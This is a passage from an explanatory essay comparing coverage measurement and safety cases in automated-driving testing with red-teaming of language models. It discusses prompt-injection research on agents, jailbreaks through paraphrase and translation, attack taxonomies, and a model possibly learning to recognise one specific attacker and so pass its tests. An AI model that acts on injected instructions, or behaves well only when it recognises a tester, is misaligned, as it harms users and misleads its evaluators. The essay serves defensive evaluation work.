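The star discrepancy is the largest discrepancy of any region. In the example, the interval from 1 to 4 seconds contains two of the three tests but covers only 30% of the range, so its discrepancy is 0.67 − 0.30 = 0.37, the highest of any interval. The fourth test lowers this maximum to 0.25. A value near 0 means that every region's share of the tests is close to its share of the range, and a value near 1 means that the tests lie almost on top of one another.

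Software testers sometimes define dispersion differently. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines it through the distance from each test to the nearest other test. For tests at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 seconds, that gives 0.1, while the first definition gives 8.8. The 0.1 looks excellent even though the tester has tried nothing after 1.2 seconds.

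Six scene parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. If one simulation takes ten seconds, a hundred computers can try them all in a little over a day. Trying every pair of values from different parameters takes fewer tests. There are 1,500 such pairs and each test covers 15, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing automated driving, is designed for this kind of coverage. It also spreads its tests according to a fixed sequence, because a limited number of random tests tends to leave larger gaps.

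For long simulations, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring which states of the world the tests reach, instead of which inputs they try. Many states may be unreachable, however, so coverage might never get close to 100%. The tester can then watch the growth

$$g=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta |V|}$$

which is the gain in coverage C per additional test, and stop when it becomes small. *WM-Cov* (2026), which deals with simulators that generate driving scenes, adds that recent tests should have found few new kinds of valid failure and that the estimated failure probability should have a narrow margin of error.

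### From a million cells to 10²⁵⁰ prompts

A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possibilities, most of them meaningless. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each position, 10⁵⁰ prompts would remain. A billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10²³ of them.

There are far more possible camera images than possible texts, so size alone does not explain why coverage is harder to measure for text. Dreossi and colleagues could reduce those images to three numbers because a drawing program turned each setting of the numbers into a plausible picture. Text and tools are harder to reduce like this, and each difference from driving weakens a different method.

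Computing dispersion requires a distance measure. Driving engineers have to decide how many metres count as much as one second, but the values of any single parameter have a clear order, and text has no agreed equivalent. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of how varied a set of texts is. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how far apart the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these changes. Six measures ranked simulated sets almost perfectly for all three changes, but none did so on real sentences. Average pairwise distance, the basis of Tava's measure of attack diversity, did worse than several alternatives, and its results changed with the embedding model. These measures also compare tests only with one another,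 so unlike the table above, they cannot identify untested regions.

Even a good distance measure would help only if similar inputs led to similar behaviour. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in another. On average, testing a single form found about 53% of the unsafe cases found with all five, and testing three forms found about 85%. A sixth form might have exposed more, since Zhou and colleagues say that their five are not a sample of any defined population.

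Star discrepancy depends on volume, so it is useful only if most of the space is worth testing. In driving, engineers can use physics to exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian crossing a road in a tenth of a second. In the prompt example, only one string in 10²⁰⁰ is sensible, so a test suite spread evenly over the space would consist entirely of gibberish. Growth in coverage is also harder to interpret for text. A conversation can always turn to a new subject, so coverage may stop growing because the attacker model has stopped producing new kinds of prompts, even though the tests haven't reached everything.

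Testing every pair of parameter values works best when each parameter has a fixed role. A brighter scene can cause a car's camera system to make errors, but it doesn't change the car's destination. An AI agent reads its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) notes that models still fail to separate instructions from data. A tester could cover every pair of sender, length and subject and still miss the most important property, which is whether the model treats a sentence in the email as a command.

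Treating each test as a separate point is harder to justify when an agent can call tools, because an agent that deletes a file or saves a note changes what it will read later. With 20 tools, there are about 10¹³ possible sequences of ten calls, even before counting what the agent writes in each call. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that maps the routes from places where a stranger can write, through the agent's decisions, to an action or a lasting change. The map distinguishes routes that tests have confirmed from blocked and untried ones, and the system does not treat a failed attack as proof of security. In the paper's experiments, it reached 98.4% of the tools and all of the environments. That is good coverage of individual tools, but an agent can still fail on an order of calls that nobody has tried.

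A chatbot samples its replies, so a single test of a cell can miss a failure. A 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs 5% of the time requires 59 runs per cell, or 59 million runs for a million cells. But repeating a request sometimes reveals little. Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times to two models at temperature 0, the least random setting. For one model, 98% of the repeats differed in wording, but no request that had received a safe answer received an unsafe one on a repeat. At that setting, a tester would learn more from new phrasings than from repeats, though chatbots in use often run at higher temperatures.

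### What driving parameters leave out

The count of a million cells is open to criticism too, because someone chose the six parameters. If what the pedestrian is carrying also matters and can take ten values, a tester who covered every cell but always used the same value has covered 10% of the larger space. According to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), much less has been written about whether recorded driving data cover the real world than about whether tests are adequate. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that some studies that search a fixed set of parameters do not discuss coverage.

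The critic is right that full coverage only ever means full coverage of someone's description. But engineers can estimate how much a description leaves out. Suppose that they sort N recorded encounters into types, and that n₁ of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at about

$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

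If 20 types of trigger each occur once in 10,000 recordings, the chance that the next recording contains an unseen type is about 0.2%. A developer could apply the same formula to chat logs. The estimate would be reasonable for ordinary use in the near future, but not for messages that people copy because they make the model fail. Driving therefore keeps an advantage only for ordinary triggers, since recordings help as little as chat logs against a person who puts misleading stickers on road signs.

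### Counting categories

Testers of language models mostly measure coverage by counting categories, not by how well their tests fill a space of possible inputs. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, scores a search by how many of six threat categories it triggered. Such a score can hide large gaps within a category. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety dataset in which only one of 839 entries about drugs mentions fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, one tester considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy.

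Ugarte and colleagues' tool combines attributes of prompts, much as car engineers combine scene parameters. It crosses 14 kinds of harm with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which makes 420 combinations, and a language model writes prompts for each. With the same number of tests, it drew nearly twice as many unsafe replies as existing fixed datasets. This is evidence that the prompts were effective, but it doesn't show that the 420 combinations cover what people might type. The researchers say a tester could add language as an attribute, but the 420 combinations don't include it, so a complete run would probably miss a failure like the refund assistant's in Polish.

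Categories can also come from real use, as in Rahn and colleagues' category search. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) measured which concepts appear in a chat benchmark, using features inside a Llama model to recognise them. Step-by-step mathematics was among the best covered concepts, and rejecting inappropriate requests was among the worst. Data from ordinary conversations may therefore contain little of what a safety tester looks for.

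For small neural networks, testers have measured coverage as the share of neurons that a test suite activates. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that this doesn't suit language models, because most neurons have nothing to do with safety and any change of subject activates new ones. They instead look for directions in the model's internal activity that stand out when it reads a small set of harmful prompts, and measure how well a test suite covers those directions. Redundant or harmless prompts then add little to the score. But the directions depend on which harmful prompts were chosen, so tests for a kind of harm missing from that set may not raise the score.

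### An audit of public benchmarks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers, then organised the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types. They sorted these types into a grid of four attacker goals by six techniques and checked which of the 24 cells six public benchmarks test.

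| Attacker's goal | Types of attack | Techniques tested, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce harmful output | 377 | 4 |
| Take control of the system or its tools | 68 | 1 |
| Obtain private information | 35 | 1 |
| Disrupt the service | 27 | 0 |

The benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises coverage to about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the goal that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the first figure because the second confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. But weighting all cells equally is also a choice, and neither figure measures how much harm the attacks do. One of the six covered cells contains no attack type in the researchers' taxonomy, although two benchmarks test it. People judged 92% of a sample of the automatic classifications correct,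 so classification errors are unlikely to explain the empty row. Private test suites may fill some of the gaps.

Researchers can also use coverage to compare searches. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of 34 prompt-injection techniques and count a technique as covered if at least one attack with it succeeds. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their search covered more than 90% of the techniques, and no method they compared it with exceeded 65%. But their search is designed to work through this taxonomy, which gives it an advantage on this measure. Because the measure counts only successes, a low value can mean either a robust target or a weak search.

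Counting distinct vulnerabilities is still a useful check on the attack success rate. Damianakis and Psounis compare two versions of ASPIRE, one that only refined attacks it had already found and one that only looked for new ones. The first succeeded more often, at 45.5% against 40.0%, but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the second found 81. The two measures can also rank defences differently. Of the three defences tested on ASPIRE, PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, but it removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%.

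A total can also hide an empty category that matters to particular users. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends that a developer who reports an evaluation "across 14 languages" state the size and origin of the data for any language it makes a claim about. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) adds that the standard benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few jurisdictions. For the shop with the refund assistant, one test in Polish may be more useful than another hundred in English.

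## What credit safety arguments give to failure search

Before the shop releases its refund assistant, someone has to explain why the test results justify the release. Makers of automated cars write this explanation down as a *safety case*. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

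The shop's main claim could be that the assistant wrongly pays out on at most one request in 1,000. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the assistant checks every claimed approval against the shop's records, and that the test requests resemble the ones customers send. Test results are evidence for the narrower claims, and the argument is the reasoning for why these make the main claim true. Evidence for one claim may be useless for another. Ten thousand failed attempts by an attacker model support the claim that this attacker rarely succeeds, but they provide very little evidence about late requests in Polish.

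### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a fault or an attack, sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Suppose the engineers in the crosswalk example know about low sun and bicycles at night but have never thought of heavy rain or mirrors.

| Area | Scenarios at the crosswalk | Encounters in 10 million |
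|---|---|---|
| 1: known, not hazardous | Daylight, lit street at night | 9,952,999 |
| 2: known, hazardous | Low sun, bicycle at night | 35,000 |
| 3: unknown, hazardous | Heavy rain, large mirror | 12,001 |
| 4: unknown, not hazardous | None in this example | 0 |

The engineers can reduce Area 2 by repairing the car or keeping it off the road in those conditions. Area 3 is harder because they don't know what it contains. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* (safety of the intended functionality) explains that the priority is to discover unknown hazardous scenarios.

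The 2022 edition of the ISO standard has one clause for evaluating known scenarios and another for unknown ones. For known scenarios, engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then test the whole system. In the 2021 draft, ISO suggests deliberately introducing possible triggering conditions during these tests. For unknown scenarios, engineers have to evaluate the remaining risk, and the draft lists long-term vehicle tests and simulation among the validation methods. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the car must behave safely in known scenarios, and the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones must be sufficiently low.

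Failure search is useful for moving scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. If a search finds the mirror, Area 3 shrinks from 12,001 encounters to 12,000. If it finds the rain instead, Area 3 shrinks to one encounter. In both cases the engineers can report one new scenario, but they cannot tell from the search how much of Area 3 is left.

They would learn more about what remains from a random sample of ordinary encounters. A sample of 3,000 has about a 97% chance of including at least one encounter in heavy rain, but it would almost certainly miss the mirror. A search might find the mirror in an afternoon, so the two methods work best together.

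The rate at which a search finds new types of failure gives limited evidence about the failures it has missed. Suppose a search makes 2,000 attempts and finds four types of failure that each occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next attempt finds a new type at about 4/2,000, or 0.2%. That estimate applies only to further attempts by the same search, because encounters on the road come from a different distribution. It is rough even for the search itself if the search adapts as it goes, since the method assumes independent samples.

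The developer sets an *acceptance criterion* for how much remaining risk is tolerable. One example in the 2021 draft is a limit of one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. If X is a million, the zero-failure bound means that the car has to drive about three million representative kilometres without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. A criterion can also compare physical effects. For a lane-keeping system that steers when it shouldn't, the draft suggests comparing the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to be able to control. A search over steering errors could support this second kind of claim quite directly, because the claim depends on how bad the worst disturbance is.

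### The argument that UL 4600 evaluates

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for fully autonomous vehicles, in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) explains that the standard concentrates on the quality of the safety argument. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a test. The article quotes Philip Koopman, who helped to develop the standard: "We're not standardizing the product." In Ansys' *UL4600 Making the Case*, Koopman adds that a company first has to define a suitably rigorous safety case for its design and then show measurably that it complies with that case.

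Under such a standard, a search result gets credit only as support for a claim. The track study by Fremont and colleagues shows what a developer might need beyond simulation results. Suppose a company claims that its car keeps a safe distance from a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. Nearly all the simulated cases were safe, but the company also has to show that cases that are safe in simulation are safe on the road. The evidence for that was 14 of 15 track runs, and if the runs were independent, the true share could plausibly be as low as 68%. The weakest part of the argument therefore rests on 15 runs, and more simulations would not strengthen it.

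Untested conditions raise a similar problem. Extending the results to a pedestrian who hesitates for a time between two tested values requires a reason to believe that the car behaves similarly in between. Because the study's search included only one pedestrian, a claim about two would need different evidence.

A company that chooses its own safety argument can pick claims that its tests happen to support, so an assessor has to ask which claims are missing as well as whether the stated ones hold.

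### How a simulator has to earn credibility

The newest UN rules on automated driving make the simulator itself part of the evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN body that harmonises vehicle rules voted for them on 24 June 2026. One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, governs vehicle approval and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. A country can decline to incorporate such a regulation if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

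According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft of the global text requires manufacturers to describe the scope, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty of their simulation software. They also have to estimate numerical errors and explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in the rule. Under these requirements, Fremont and colleagues would have to document and explain each mismatch they found between their simulator and the track, and a team using CARLA would have to account for verdicts that change when the same test runs twice.

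Earlier rules contained the same principle. The UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, and the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging results from these toolchains.

Failure search fits into Regulation 185 where manufacturers choose their scenarios. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers must use suitable techniques to explore the space of scenario parameters, and must identify normal, critical and failure situations. In their safety case, they must also explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries", and state the metrics and targets behind that judgement. Assessors then look at the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

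A search that works well may do badly on this requirement. It concentrates its tests in the small part of the domain where the car fails and leaves wide gaps elsewhere. A manufacturer would therefore need a more even set of tests alongside the search. The regulation keeps road testing as one of its three sources of evidence, and ordinary miles are still the most direct way to estimate how often an unknown failure occurs. Foretellix, which sells coverage tools, claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes are the ones that keep road testing.

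Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let them take scenarios from the claims in the manufacturer's safety case and run them virtually, provided the simulator's documented scope includes them. The scope statement matters because an assessor who reuses a simulator outside that scope would repeat the manufacturer's mistakes.

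Much of the detail in the UN regulation on automated driving is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which catalogues the papers of UN working groups, lists a British paper from September on mismatches between the regulation's requirements and its assessment rules, including requirements that no assessment rule covers. A European Commission paper lists open questions about credibility and testing. The official guidance may not be adopted until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the regulation could take effect first. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

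### What the EU asks of language-model developers

The nearest equivalent for language models is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the developers of the most advanced models. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, the drafters assumed there would be only 5 to 15 such developers. Developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

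Under the code, a developer identifies a model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. It then tests for each risk with methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki adds that the developer has to estimate each risk's likelihood and severity. The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

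According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods of *elicitation*, meaning ways of getting a model to show what it can do. These methods must match the abilities of people likely to misuse the model and the setting in which the developer expects people to use it. Examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools or additional training.

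Strong elicitation is better suited to supporting claims about what a model cannot do than claims about how likely harm is. If a developer claims that a model can't carry out a certain cyber attack, a failed test is weak evidence when the tester gave up early or had fewer tools than a real criminal. To estimate likelihood, the developer needs to know not only what happens when someone tries hard, but also how many people will try and how often ordinary use leads to the same harm.

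| | Draft UN Regulation 185 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence concerns | A vehicle with its driving system, within a stated domain | A model that other companies may build into many products |
| What search has to show | Suitable exploration of scenario parameters | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely misusers |
| How developers show that the tests are relevant | Coverage metrics and targets for the domain | Risk scenarios and the expected setting of use |
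| Who receives the evidence | Authorities that approve the vehicle | The AI Office |

Coverage targets like those in Regulation 185 would be hard to add to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), because nobody has a list of the uses of a general-purpose model. The code's safety and security chapter is for providers of models, not of AI systems, whereas a safety case for a car includes its brakes, emergency procedures and human operator, all of which mattered in the Tempe crash.

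The word "red-teaming" can also make it unclear which claim a test supports. ASIS International reports that developers who follow the code use frequent red-teaming to find gaps in the security of their own networks. A successful defence in these tests supports the claim that thieves can't steal the model, but it isn't evidence about what the model will do for a customer.

### Which claim GPT-Red's results support

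OpenAI's 2026 paper on GPT-Red is a research paper, not a safety case, but it contains the kind of result that a developer would cite in one. GPT-Red had a success rate of less than 4% against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. This directly supports only the narrow claim that GPT-Red, given the competition's access to the conversation and a limited number of practice queries, rarely made this version of GPT-5.6 carry out the specified harmful actions in those scenarios.

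A developer who wanted to conclude that criminals rarely succeed against the product would also have to assume that real attackers are no stronger than GPT-Red and that the product exposes the model in places similar to the tested ones. The held-out attacks succeeded much more often, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption.

A claim about ordinary use belongs in a separate branch of the safety case, with evidence such as OpenAI's replays of past conversations. Combining the two branches into one safety score would hide which one was weak.

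### From a clean search to a safe release

Suppose the shop runs a search against its refund assistant and finds nothing. To get from there to "safe enough to release", it needs four steps:

1. The search was strong enough to find a weakness if there was one.
2. The search space contained the inputs that matter.
3. The failure oracle would have recognised a wrong payment.
4. Whatever failures remain are rarer than the acceptance criterion allows.

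The first three steps determine how much a clean result should reassure the shop about a particular weakness. Let π be the chance, before the search, that the weakness exists, and s the chance that the search would have reported it. After a clean search, the chance that the weakness exists is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}$$

If π is 50%, the results for some invented conditions are:

| Conditions | s | Chance that the weakness is still there |
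|---|---|---|
| Search finds it 90% of the time | 0.90 | 9% |
| The judge also recognises only 65% of successes | 0.59 | 29% |
| The inputs that trigger it also have a 30% chance of lying outside the search space | 0.41 | 37% |

The three probabilities can be multiplied only if they are independent, and a search that triggers the weakness many times gives the judge more than one opportunity to detect it. Still, a strong attacker can support only a fairly weak conclusion when the other two steps are doubtful.

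Search alone can partly support the first step. The shop could plant 20 known weaknesses in copies of the assistant and count how many the search finds. If it finds 18, s is about 0.9 for weaknesses like the planted ones, although natural weaknesses may be harder to trigger. Outperforming other searches on the same target, as GPT-Red outperformed people, is also evidence. But this evidence becomes less reliable as the target changes. GPT-Red did well against GPT-5.1, but a low success rate on a model trained against its attacks could mean either that the model is robust or that it has learned to recognise GPT-Red in particular.

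For the second step, the shop needs its logs, a written description of the domain and some measure of coverage. Searching a different space can show that the first search left something out, but finding nothing there doesn't prove that the two spaces together are complete. The third step needs people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, or direct checks of the payment records. A search can expose a judge's errors, as Hong and colleagues' attacker did with the remark about cats, but it can't show that the judge guiding it is reliable.

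Search alone cannot establish the fourth step, because the rate at which a search finds failures is not the rate at which they occur in use. If the shop samples 3,000 past requests at random and the assistant handles all of them correctly, the zero-failure bound implies that wrong payments occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. That is enough to support the shop's main claim for ordinary customers, without any search. Fraudsters will look for whatever failure remains, so for them the shop has to replace this step with an argument about effort and damage, based on measures such as a limit on the size of each refund and an alarm when claims of approval suddenly increase.

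A search needs much less support when it finds a failure than when it finds none. A single confirmed failure refutes a safety case that depends on the assistant never paying out on an approval it can't check. It doesn't refute a safety case that depends on how often the assistant does so, because the request that caused the failure may be extremely rare.

### Do driving standards fit language models?

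Khlaaf's objection to assessing a general-purpose model without a defined use applies to safety cases too. The refund assistant is an easier case, since the shop can say who uses it, what it may do and how often a wrong payment is tolerable. The shop can also compare the assistant with its own staff, much as car makers compare cars with traffic statistics. This suggests driving standards could suit individual products even if they don't suit the models underneath. But the shop can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know the shop's deadline for refunds, so neither can write the complete argument alone.

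The scope of ISO 21448 is a second obstacle. The standard excludes security attacks and deliberate abuse, such as fooling a hands-on-wheel sensor with a substitute hand. A chatbot developer who followed it exactly could leave out the failures that most red-teaming looks for, and would need a security argument as well as a safety argument.

Some of the difficulties also affect newer cars, because several companies now use a single AI model for the whole task of driving, from camera images to decisions. Japan told a UN working group in October that such systems are hard to inspect, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. In a car with separate perception and planning software, Fremont and colleagues could trace a collision to the perception software. A language model has no such separation between its parts, so developers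 can rarely argue in a safety case that repairing one part has left the others unchanged.

Updates make this worse. A Dutch proposal from October would have UN rules regulate AI through companies' management processes, partly to avoid approving a vehicle again after every change to its model. That would be practical for chatbots, whose developers release new versions every few months, but search evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. GPT-5.4, for example, behaved differently from GPT-5.2 on many measures, sometimes for the worse. If the shop's supplier replaces the model behind the refund assistant, the search has to be repeated, along with the tests on planted weaknesses and on the sample of past requests.
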